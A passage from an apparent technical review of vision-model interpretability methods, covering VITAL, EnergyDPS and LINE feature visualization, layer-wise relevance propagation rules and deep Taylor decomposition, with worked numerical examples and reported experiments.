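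VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are (4, 2, 9) in the synthesized image and, once sorted, (0, 1, 5) in the reference. Matching smallest to smallest and largest to largest gives the targets (1, 0, 5), so the mean squared error is (9 + 4 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. Gradient descent on the image reduces this error. The method discourages repeating one pattern everywhere, because that would create too many high activations.

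The reference patches for a hidden unit may share a background that has nothing to do with the unit, so VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit. It computes this relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes deep Taylor decomposition's rules.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics. The table shows how often ResNet50 itself and a separate CLIP model assigned the images to the intended class.

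| Images for ResNet50 | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The 58 participants in the VITAL user study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. MACO's score here is surprisingly low given how well its images transferred in Fel and colleagues' tests. The two research groups used different networks and image sizes, which may explain part of the difference. The difference suggests that such scores depend heavily on the setup.

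VITAL's high recognition rates show that its images resemble the class, as expected from a method that copies the statistics of photographs of that class. They are weaker evidence of what the network relies on, because if a unit also responds to something absent from the reference images, nothing in the method favors including it. For hidden units, the result also depends on whether the relevance scores are right. VITAL avoids a separate generative model, but its images are closer to dataset images and share some of their weaknesses.

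### Sampling instead of maximizing: EnergyDPS

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to maximization itself, because the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, suppose each of the 150,528 values in a color image follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is all zeros, but a typical sample has a norm of about 388, the square root of 150,528. So searching only for the peak can produce an atypical image even with a perfect density model.

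Zhou and colleagues instead look for a whole distribution q. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and among all distributions that meet this condition, q should differ as little as possible from the distribution p of natural images. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the solution is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z

where s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly it counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If s(x) is the log-probability of a class and β is 1, q is the same p(x | c) whose peak the tutorial's objective finds.

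Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. If β ≈ 2.3, exp(β) is about 10, and multiplying each group's share by exp(β × activation) gives weights of about 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The three groups then supply about 32%, 32% and 36% of the samples, whereas maximization would show only the last group.

Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image and adjusts the process to raise the activation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 features from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on a layer of the vision model DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model, and tuned all three to reach similar activations.

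Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images expressed a shared concept. The average human ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS.

EnergyDPS's clearer images produced average activations similar to MACO's (16.2 versus 16.5). But a strong activation does not show that everything in the image contributes to it, since a diffusion model can add a convincing background. Zhou and colleagues warn that their prior may also favor natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model's output.

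### Proposals from a language model: LINE

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, it also proposes a more general concept based on the three with the highest scores. For one unit, the search began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and settled on "weightlifting".

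The search starts from the names of ImageNet classes, but the language model contributed new concepts that made up 25% of the winners on average. The CoSy benchmark checks whether generated pictures of a concept activate the unit more than control images do. LINE's average score on it was 0.95 out of 1, against 0.84 for the next-best method. But CoSy uses the same image generator as LINE, and when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different one, its score fell, though it was still the highest.

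They therefore also measured how well each label predicted the unit's activations across real images. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.05. This may be partly because most images have nothing to do with any one concept. Even so, a label that fits a unit's strongest responses may not predict its other responses well.

LINE's pictures look natural but often activate the unit less than DiffExplainer's do. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient methods exploiting meaningless artifacts. They may be right, but the gap would also appear if the unit responded to something the language model could not name. In one failure, the initial labels were unrelated to the feature, which involved graduation clothes, and LINE never found it.

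Zhou and colleagues argue that text prompts create a bottleneck, because many features are too fine-grained or too hard to describe in words. They did not test LINE, but the argument applies to it too, since LINE can only find concepts that a language model proposes and an image generator can draw. This restriction makes its prior one of the strongest. LINE partly compensates by keeping the score of every concept it tries, so users can see which other concepts also activated the unit.

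## Deep Taylor decomposition of a single layer (2015)

### Relevance propagation before deep Taylor decomposition

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain individual predictions rather than interpret units. LRP treats the score f(x) as the relevance of the output unit and passes it back one layer at a time until each pixel has a share.

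The main requirement is conservation. The relevances in every layer must sum to the output:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

Here j and i index the units of two neighboring layers, with j closer to the output, and p indexes the pixels. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into each node also flows out of it.

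Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints such as conservation rather than by a single algorithm. They warned that conservation doesn't determine a unique decomposition or guarantee a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's output among its features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The relevances sum to the output, but they all have the same sign, so a feature that counts against the class appears to count for it.

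An actual rule has to specify how much relevance each unit passes to each of its inputs. Let z_ij = x_i·w_ij be the contribution of input i to unit j, and let z_j be the sum of these contributions plus the bias. The most basic rule is

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

where R_i←j is the amount that unit j passes to input i. The relevance of input i is the total it receives from all units j.

Under this rule, the shares can become arbitrarily large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because z_j is then close to zero. The bias also breaks conservation. For example, the unit max(0, 2x − 4) has an activation of 6 at x = 5, but the input's contribution is 10, so the rule passes back (10/6)·6 = 10 instead of 6.

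Bach and colleagues offered two alternatives. The ε rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, which limits the shares but absorbs some relevance. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Leaving out biases, later papers write it as

R_i←j = (α·z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β·z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻)·R_j, with α − β = 1

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts. (Bach and colleagues used the opposite sign for β, so their condition was α + β = 1.)

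The choice matters even for one unit. In the example network, h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2). At the input (2, 1) the contributions are 4 and −1, and the activation is 3. If the relevance of h1 is also 3, the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | To x1 | To x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| ε rule, ε = 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| αβ rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

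According to the supplement to the 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues, users typically chose α and ε to get heatmaps of the desired quality. If users pick a rule because its heatmaps highlight the expected object, a heatmap that highlights the object is weak evidence that the network relies on it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still describes the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification.

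### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

The five researchers who wrote the deep Taylor paper had all worked on the LRP paper. They described the earlier choice of rules as "mainly heuristic" and set out to derive rules from Taylor expansions instead. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short summary of the method, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) explain that they start with a decomposition they consider correct for a single unit, then extend it to restricted inputs and more layers while changing it as little as possible. They could instead have chosen whichever rule scored best on some measure of heatmap quality, but they considered it an open question how to measure quality without bias.

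The 2015 paper assumes that the output f(x) is never negative and that f(x) = 0 means the object is absent. It then defines three properties:

- A heatmap is conservative if its relevances sum to f(x) for every input x.
- It is positive if no relevance is ever below zero.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

If f(x) = 0, a consistent heatmap must be zero everywhere. A merely conservative one could contain positive and negative relevances that cancel.

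Positivity is a strong assumption because, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge, it treats the model as if no pixel could contradict the presence of the object. In the example network, x2 lowers h1 by contributing −1 to the unit's sum. The basic rule passes that same −1 to x2, but positivity rules it out.

Consistency also doesn't determine a single heatmap, as Montavon and colleagues show with two trivial examples. One divides f(x) equally among all pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel. Both are consistent for every network, yet neither depends on how the network uses the pixels. For the example network at (2, 1), where f = 6, these heatmaps are (3, 3) and (6, 0). Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. The case for deep Taylor decomposition therefore depends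 on its derivation.

### Sensitivity analysis

A simpler way to score pixels is to use squared derivatives:

R_p = (∂f/∂x_p)²

This is sensitivity analysis. The scores sum to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the function's local variation rather than its value. At (2, 1) the example network computes 3·x1, so its gradient is (3, 0) and the scores are (9, 0). At (4, 2) the output doubles from 6 to 12, but the scores remain (9, 0).

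*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. Sensitivity analysis assigns high scores to parts of the street that contain no evidence of a scooter, because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the class score.

Montavon and colleagues show that sensitivity analysis is a kind of Taylor expansion around a point very close to x, in the direction in which f falls fastest. For example, subtracting 0.01 times the gradient from (2, 1) gives (1.97, 1), and the output falls from 6 to 5.91. The expansion assigns this difference of 0.09 to the inputs and leaves 5.91 unexplained. Explaining the whole output requires a reference point where f is zero.

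### Taylor decomposition of the whole network

Such a reference point is a root point. If f(x̃) = 0, the first-order expansion around x̃ gives each pixel the relevance

R_p = (∂f/∂x_p at x̃)·(x_p − x̃_p)

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical detector of buildings. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference x − x̃ would then contain only the building, and pixels in the sky and trees would have no relevance. More generally, a root point should remove whatever makes f positive and change as little else as possible, which suggests choosing the root nearest to x:

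minimize ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0, with ξ a permitted input

If f has a continuous gradient and any input is permitted, the gradient at the nearest root x̃ points in the same direction as x − x̃. Each product of their matching components is then zero or positive, so the heatmap is positive. It need not be conservative, because the higher-order terms may not be zero.

In practice it is hard to find a good root. The search needs many evaluations of the network and can get stuck in a local optimum. Even a successful search may not help, because the nearest root for a large network often looks identical to the original image, as Montavon and colleagues note in the 2017 journal version. As with adversarial examples, the search removes the network's evidence for the building but leaves the building visible, so x − x̃ is a faint pattern that nobody can interpret. Bach and colleagues considered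 searching along a straight line from x to the nearest example of another class, but a mixture of two photographs is usually not a natural image.

A single expansion may also be unsuitable for a complicated function. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = x·y in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Near the origin, x and y matter only jointly, and a first-order expansion has no term for a joint effect.

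### Gradient × input

For ReLU networks without biases, one root is always easy to find by shrinking the input toward zero. This keeps the same units active, so a point such as 0.001·x lies in the same linear region as x and has an output close to zero. In the limit, the Taylor expansion is exact and gives gradient × input.

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues interpret this product to mean that a feature is relevant only if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the same product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

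At (2, 1), gradient × input gives (2·3, 1·0) = (6, 0). The origin is the example network's only root, because it is the only permitted input where h2 = x1 + x2 is zero. But the gradient near the origin depends on the direction of approach. Close to the x2 axis, where h1 is inactive, the gradient is (1, 1) instead of (3, 0). Multiplying that gradient by the input would give (2, 1), which sums to 3 instead of 6.

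The basic LRP rule also gives (6, 0). It passes (4, −1) back from h1 and (2, 1) from h2, and the two amounts for x2 cancel. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) includes a theorem that the ε rule is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, which holds when ε is negligible. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains this most clearly by treating the rule as ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinear function's derivative replaced by its output divided by its input. For an active ReLU, the derivative and this ratio are both 1.

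Samek and colleagues object that the origin is usually far from the input, so the decomposition compares the input with an almost empty image rather than with the same scene minus the object. They blame this for spurious negative relevances.

### Deriving rules for one layer

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search for a root of the whole network by finding a separate root for each unit. The simplest case is the one-layer design that the example network follows, here with biases:

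h_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j)

f = Σ_j h_j

Montavon and colleagues require every bias b_j to be zero or negative. All units are then inactive when the input is zero, so the origin is always a root. With a positive bias there might be no root. For example, max(0, x + 1) is never zero if x cannot be negative.

The derivation begins at the output, whose relevance is f. A root for this step is a set of hidden activations that sum to zero. Since ReLU activations cannot be negative, all of them must be zero. The derivative of f with respect to each h_j is 1, so the expansion gives

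R_j = 1·(h_j − 0) = h_j

Each hidden unit's relevance equals its activation.

The next step is to divide R_j among the inputs. If a unit is inactive, it has no relevance to pass on. If it is active, choose a direction v and look for a root on the line x̃ = x + t·v. The unit's sum equals h_j at x and must fall to zero at x̃:

h_j + t·Σ_i v_i·w_ij = 0

Solving for t gives

x_i − x̃_i = h_j·v_i / Σ_i′ v_i′·w_i′j

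On the active side of the root, the derivative with respect to x_i is w_ij. Multiplying the two gives the amount passed to input i:

R_i←j = (v_i·w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′·w_i′j)·R_j

The fractions sum to 1 whatever the direction, provided the denominator is not zero. Conservation therefore says nothing about which direction to choose. That choice determines the whole rule, and Montavon and colleagues base it on which inputs are permitted. They pick a direction, check that the line or segment stays within the permitted inputs and contains a root, and substitute the direction into the formula. Writing w⁺ and w⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a weight, the three main rules are:

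| Rule | Permitted inputs | Direction v_i | Share of R_j in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | Any real numbers | w_ij | w_ij² |
| z-plus | Zero or above | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | x_i·w_ij⁺ |
| Bounded-input | From l_i to u_i, with l_i ≤ 0 ≤ u_i | x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, x_i − u_i if w_ij < 0 | (x_i − l_i)·w_ij⁺ + (x_i − u_i)·w_ij⁻ |

The w-squared rule follows the unit's gradient to the nearest root. The value of x_i affects its relevance only through the unit's activation, so an input of zero can receive relevance if its weight is large.

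When inputs cannot be negative, as with activations from an earlier ReLU layer, the nearest root may lie outside the permitted range. The z-plus rule instead finds a root by shrinking all inputs with positive weights toward zero and leaving the others unchanged. Once those inputs reach zero, only negative contributions and the bias remain, so the unit must have become inactive along the way. This guarantees a permitted root, though not always the nearest one, which would take an optimization to find. The method provides a derivation for the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, previously a heuristic setting.

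The bounded-input rule is for pixels. Its segment runs to the point where each pixel is at its minimum or maximum, whichever makes the unit's sum lower. Both terms in its formula are zero or positive. Because of the second term, a pixel with a negative weight can receive positive relevance for being below its maximum, whereas the z-plus rule gives such a pixel no relevance.

Montavon and colleagues prove that all three rules are consistent for this kind of network, each on its own range of inputs. The derivation also accounts for the bias. For the unit max(0, 2x − 4) at x = 5, the root is x = 2 and the relevance is 2·(5 − 2) = 6, where the basic LRP rule gave 10. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists the root point and the division of the bias as two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition. For a single active ReLU unit, choosing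 the root also determines how the bias is divided, because the amounts −w_ij·x̃_i sum to the bias.

### The example network at (2, 1)

Both hidden units have an activation of 3 at (2, 1), so each has a relevance of 3 to pass on.

The z-plus rule finds a root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. In h1, only x1 has a positive weight, so x2 stays at 1 while x1 falls from 2 to 0.5, which makes 2·x1 − x2 zero at the root (0.5, 1). The relevance of x1 is 2·(2 − 0.5) = 3, and the relevance of x2 is −1·(1 − 1) = 0. Both weights in h2 are positive, so both inputs shrink together to the root (0, 0), which gives relevance 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. Adding the relevances from h1 and h2 gives the heatmap (3 + 2, 0 + 1) = (5, 1).

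The w-squared rule splits the relevance of h1 4 to 1, into 2.4 and 0.6, and the relevance of h2 equally, into 1.5 and 1.5. Adding these shares for each input gives the heatmap (3.9, 2.1). However, the rule does not, strictly speaking, apply here, because its root for h2 is (0.5, −0.5), which is not a permitted input.

An exact search for the nearest permitted root would find (0.8, 1.6) for h1 and (0, 0) for h2, which gives (4.4, 1.6). The z-plus rule misses the closer root of h1 because it searches only one segment.

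For the bounded-input rule, suppose both inputs may range from 0 to 4. The rule then splits the relevance of h1 between the first and second inputs in the ratio 4 to 3, since 2·2 = 4 and (1 − 4)·(−1) = 3. The heatmap is about (3.71, 2.29).

| Method | Root for h1 | Root for h2 | Relevance of (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| z-plus rule | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
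| Nearest permitted root | (0.8, 1.6) | (0, 0) | (4.4, 1.6) |
| w-squared rule | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.9, 2.1) |
| Bounded-input rule, 0 to 4 | (1.14, 2.29) | (0, 0) | (3.71, 2.29) |

All five heatmaps sum to 6 and contain no negative values. The last one also depends on the upper limit for x2, which is not part of the network. If that limit were 1, the bounded-input rule would give (5, 1), the same as z-plus. As the limit rises, the heatmap approaches (2, 4), although the input and output stay the same.

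### Why the heatmaps disagree

Setting x2 to zero leaves the output at 6, because h1 rises from 3 to 4 while h2 falls from 3 to 2. Someone who takes relevance to mean the effect of removing a feature would therefore expect x2 to have zero relevance, as it does with gradient × input.

This reading has some support in the journal version of the deep Taylor paper, where Montavon and colleagues discuss functions that are a sum of separate terms, one per pixel. If each pixel has an "off" value at which its term is zero, a pixel's relevance is the drop in output when it is switched off. But they present this as a special case, and it does not cover the example network, because h1 depends on both inputs together.

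Setting x1 to zero instead lowers the output from 6 to 1. The drops for x1 and x2 are therefore 5 and 0, which sum to 5. No conservative heatmap can match both, because its values must sum to the output, 6. The z-plus rule matches the drop for x1, and gradient × input matches the drop for x2.

Removing the inputs one after the other accounts for the full 6, but the result depends on the order. If x1 is removed first, the output falls by 5 and then by 1, which gives (5, 1). If x2 is removed first, the output falls by 0 and then by 6, which gives (6, 0). In larger networks, the rules need not match any order of removal. Still, the example shows that an output can be divided in more than one reasonable way when features interact.

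A more serious difficulty is that the z-plus heatmap can depend on how the network computes its function. Consider a second network:

g = max(0, 3·x1) + max(0, x2 − 2·x1)

Both f and g equal 3·x1 where x2 is at most 2·x1, and x1 + x2 elsewhere. The two networks therefore have the same output for every permitted input, and g has the same one-layer design with zero biases. At (2, 1), only the first unit of g is active, and it does not depend on x2, so the z-plus rule gives (6, 0) for g but (5, 1) for f. The w-squared rule also gives (6, 0) for g. Gradient × input gives (6, 0) for both networks because it depends only on the function.

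The 1 that z-plus assigns to x2 in the first network reflects x2's contribution to h2, but the rule leaves out x2's equal and opposite contribution to h1. So (5, 1) describes the internal computation incompletely and also poorly predicts the effect of removing x2.

Gradient × input has the drawback that it can change abruptly. It gives (3, 0) at (1, 1.99) but (1, 2.01) at (1, 2.01), where h1 has become inactive, even though the output rises only from 3 to 3.01. The z-plus rule gives about (1.01, 1.99) and (1, 2.01) at these points. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations, and they show the same contrast with the function max(x1, x2). It is reasonable to want a heatmap to be continuous, but continuity is not enough to determine which heatmap is right, because the z-plus rule is also continuous for g, where it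 gives (3, 0) and (3, 0.01) at the same two points.

### A digit beside a distractor

Montavon and colleagues tested the one-layer case on 28 × 56 pixel images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with 400 hidden units to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. The target output was 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 otherwise, so that all positive examples would have about the same total relevance. They kept the biases at or below zero throughout training, as the theory requires.

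"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" compared sensitivity analysis, a Taylor expansion of the whole network around the nearest root, and deep Taylor decomposition with the w-squared and bounded-input rules. The bounded-input rule used the range of pixel values, from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, as its limits. The whole-network expansion used as an approximate root the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value.

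| Method | Total relevance | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Not conserved | Uneven, with considerable relevance at the empty image border |
| Whole-network Taylor, nearest root | A large fraction lost | Selective but incomplete |
| w-squared rule | Conserved | Blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digit |
| Bounded-input rule | Conserved | Blurred, but complete and well aligned |

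Montavon and colleagues had already proved that the two deep Taylor rules conserve relevance, so the conservation results mainly check the implementation. The loss in the whole-network expansion is more informative. Stopping at a tenth of the output leaves up to a tenth unassigned, and the rest of the loss presumably comes from the expansion's remainder term. This loss supports the decision to expand each unit separately.

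The distractor makes the test harder than one with a single digit, because a method that highlighted all pen strokes would mark both digits. However, all four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, so the main result does not show that any of them is more accurate than another. The judgments about completeness and alignment were visual and assume that a good heatmap covers the whole digit. If the network relied on only part of the digit, an incomplete heatmap could be more accurate. The misalignment of the w-squared heatmaps fits the formula, which does not account for whether a particular pixel is black or white.

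The supplement compares deep Taylor decomposition with the older LRP rules on these digits and on larger networks. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across models and datasets without tuning, while the best LRP settings varied. With α = 2 and β = 1, for instance, LRP produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. But Montavon and colleagues found that LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. They left explaining this advantage to future work.

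## Relevance rules for deep networks (2015 to 2023)

### The missing function

In a one-layer network, each hidden unit's relevance equals its activation, so the relevance is a known function of the inputs. In a deeper network, a lower unit's relevance comes from the layers above, and no simple formula links it to the activations below the unit.

Relevance can be written as a function of the activations in one layer. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek and colleagues explain that these activations determine all later activations, and therefore the whole backward pass. But computing this function means running the rest of the network forwards and then redistributing relevance back down, so expanding it directly would bring back the difficulties of expanding the whole network at once.

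In their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues substitute a simpler function, which they call a relevance model, that estimates a unit's relevance from the activations below it. They propose two such models, one trained and one training-free. Both have the same form as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply.

### The min-max relevance model

The trained version, called the min-max model, estimates the relevance of unit k as

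R̂_k = Σ_j y_j, with y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·v_ij + a_j)

where the x_i are activations in a lower layer and the y_j are hidden units of the relevance model itself. The bias of each hidden unit depends on the relevances R_l in a higher layer:

a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l·v_lj + d_j)

Training adjusts v and d to minimize the mean squared error between R̂_k and the relevance that unit k actually received.

The bias a_j can never be positive, as the one-layer derivation requires. It also acts as an inhibitor, since it can keep y_j at zero when nothing relevant in the higher layer matches the feature y_j detects. For example, in the task with two digits side by side, a stroke in the distractor digit could activate a stroke detector in the network but receive no relevance.

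Because the rules divide up the estimate R̂_k, conservation is only as accurate as the estimate. The larger drawback is having to train a relevance model for each unit. Montavon and colleagues argue that users should be able to explain a network that took weeks or months to train without this extra training.

### The training-free model

The second model starts from the z-plus rule. Suppose this rule has already passed relevance down to unit k from the units l above it:

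R_k = Σ_l (x_k·w_kl⁺ / Σ_k′ x_k′·w_k′l⁺)·R_l

Every term contains x_k, so the relevance is x_k multiplied by a factor:

R_k = x_k·d_k, with d_k = Σ_l (w_kl⁺·R_l / Σ_k′ x_k′·w_k′l⁺)

If unit k pools a group of ReLU units with activations x_j, then x_k is their sum multiplied by a pooling ratio c_k. The ratio is 1 when the unit adds them up. When it keeps only the largest, c_k is the largest activation divided by the sum. This gives

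R_k = (Σ_j x_j)·c_k·d_k

Montavon and colleagues treat c_k and d_k as constants, a step that later critics disputed. They argue that both depend only weakly on the individual x_j. Doubling all the activations in the group leaves c_k unchanged, for instance, and d_k mainly reflects the relevance found in higher layers.

With both factors fixed, R_k is a one-layer network multiplied by a positive constant. The constant does not change the network's roots, so the rules from the one-layer case still apply.

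The argument can be repeated one layer down only if each new relevance is again an activation multiplied by a factor. The z-plus rule guarantees this because each share has x_i as a factor. The w-squared and bounded-input rules do not, since both can give relevance to an input whose value is zero. The training-free method therefore uses the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, where the process ends and another rule can be used.

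### The backward pass as an algorithm

For an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output unit to its logit, and that of the other output units to zero.
3. Starting at the top, compute Z_j = Σ_i x_i·w_ij⁺ for each unit j in the layer. This is the sum of its positive contributions.
4. Compute S_j = R_j / Z_j, or zero if Z_j is zero.
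5. Give each unit i in the layer below the relevance R_i = x_i·Σ_j w_ij⁺·S_j.
6. At a pooling unit, divide the relevance among the pooled units in proportion to their activations.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 down to the first layer. There, use the bounded-input rule and add up the relevances of each pixel's color channels.

The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, and consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

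The example network needs a second hidden layer to show this. Let h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2) as before, and add

u1 = max(0, h1 + h2)

u2 = max(0, 2·h1 − h2)

f = u1 + u2

At the input (2, 1), h1 and h2 are both 3, u1 is 6, u2 is 3 and f is 9. The relevances of u1 and u2 are 6 and 3. The z-plus rule splits the 6 equally between h1 and h2 and assigns the 3 entirely to h1, so h1 has relevance 6 and h2 has 3. The rule also suits the first layer here because the inputs cannot be negative. In that layer, h1 passes its 6 to x1, while h2 passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, so the heatmap is (8, 1).

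The factor for h1 is its relevance divided by its activation, 6/3 = 2. At the input (1, 1) it would be 1, so it is not strictly constant. Near (2, 1) the output equals 6·x1 − 3·x2, so raising x2 lowers the output. The heatmap still gives x2 positive relevance.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested both models on the two-digit task, using a network with two hidden layers. The first layer had 400 ReLU units, summed in groups of four to make 100 pooled units. The second had 400 ReLU units, all feeding one output. They trained a min-max model for the first layer and used the bounded-input rule for the pixels.

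Sensitivity analysis and a Taylor expansion of the whole network produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps. Both versions of deep Taylor decomposition produced complete heatmaps, similar to those for the one-layer network. The min-max version nearly conserved relevance, and the training-free version conserved it fully. The two versions' heatmaps were of similar quality, so the experiment gave little reason to train relevance models.

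Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free version to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining them. These networks break some of the theory's assumptions. Many of their units have positive biases, and a unit with a positive bias may have no root. They treated each positive bias as an extra input that receives a share of the relevance, by adding it to the denominator of the rule. At x = 1, for example, the unit max(0, 2x + 4) has an activation of 6, of which the input receives 2 and the bias 4. Because the biases receive some of the relevance, the pixel relevances no longer sum to the class score.

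Both networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale activations, and the backward pass skipped them. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) later proposed a Taylor expansion for such layers, which standard LRP cannot handle.

The published evidence on ImageNet classes consisted of heatmaps for nine photographs, including one of a volcano with a zoomed portion. The heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in one picture, and mostly left out distracting backgrounds such as the grass behind a motorcycle. Sensitivity analysis concentrated on a few pixels. In the pictures of overlapping sheep and of a scooter on a busy street, considerable relevance went to the background. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to confusion in the network as well as in the heatmap.

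The heatmaps for the two networks looked very similar, which Montavon and colleagues count as an advantage because the method seems not to depend on the architecture. But a method that highlighted the main object regardless of how the network used it would also produce similar heatmaps, and judging nine photographs by eye cannot rule this out.

### The epsilon and gamma rules

Many LRP users did not adopt the z-plus rule throughout. One alternative is the older ε rule. Samek and colleagues show that it also has a Taylor interpretation, with reference point δ·x, where δ = ε / (a + ε) and a is the unit's activation. For h1 at (2, 1) with ε = 1, δ is 1/4 and the reference point is (0.5, 0.25). The first-order terms there are 3 and −0.75, the same values the ε rule gives. h1 is still 0.75 at the reference point, so the point is not quite a root, and the rule absorbs this amount of relevance.

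Another is the γ rule, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). It strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones:

R_i←j = (x_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_i′ x_i′·(w_i′j + γ·w_i′j⁺))·R_j

This rule is the same as the basic LRP rule when γ is zero, and it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. The table shows what each rule gives for the two-layer example at (2, 1), where f = 9.

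| Rule in both hidden layers | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| ε rule, ε = 1 | 7.23 | −1.69 | 5.54 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 9.33 | −0.33 | 9 |
| z-plus rule | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Basic rule in the upper layer, z-plus in the lower | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The sign of x2's relevance depends on the rule. Samek and colleagues treat relevance as an activation times a factor, and they extend this argument to the basic, ε and γ rules. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore offers a justification for all three rules, but it is not enough by itself to choose between them.

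### Different rules at different depths

The last row of the table is a composite, which uses different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues give practical reasons for this. The basic rule stays close to the gradient, which changes erratically between nearby inputs in very deep networks, so its heatmaps become noisy. They recommend it only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers, and find that the ε rule works well in the fully connected layers near the output. In convolutional layers, the effect of each pixel is hard to isolate, and a rule that favors positive contributions yields smoother heatmaps.

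In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues report that the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 (the z-plus rule) was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and the bounded-input rule near the pixels.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, note that people had justified such composites only by looking at heatmaps. They measured how much of the positive relevance falls inside a box drawn around the object:

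μ = R_in / R_tot

A second version multiplies μ by the image area divided by the box area. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and the weighted score is 2.

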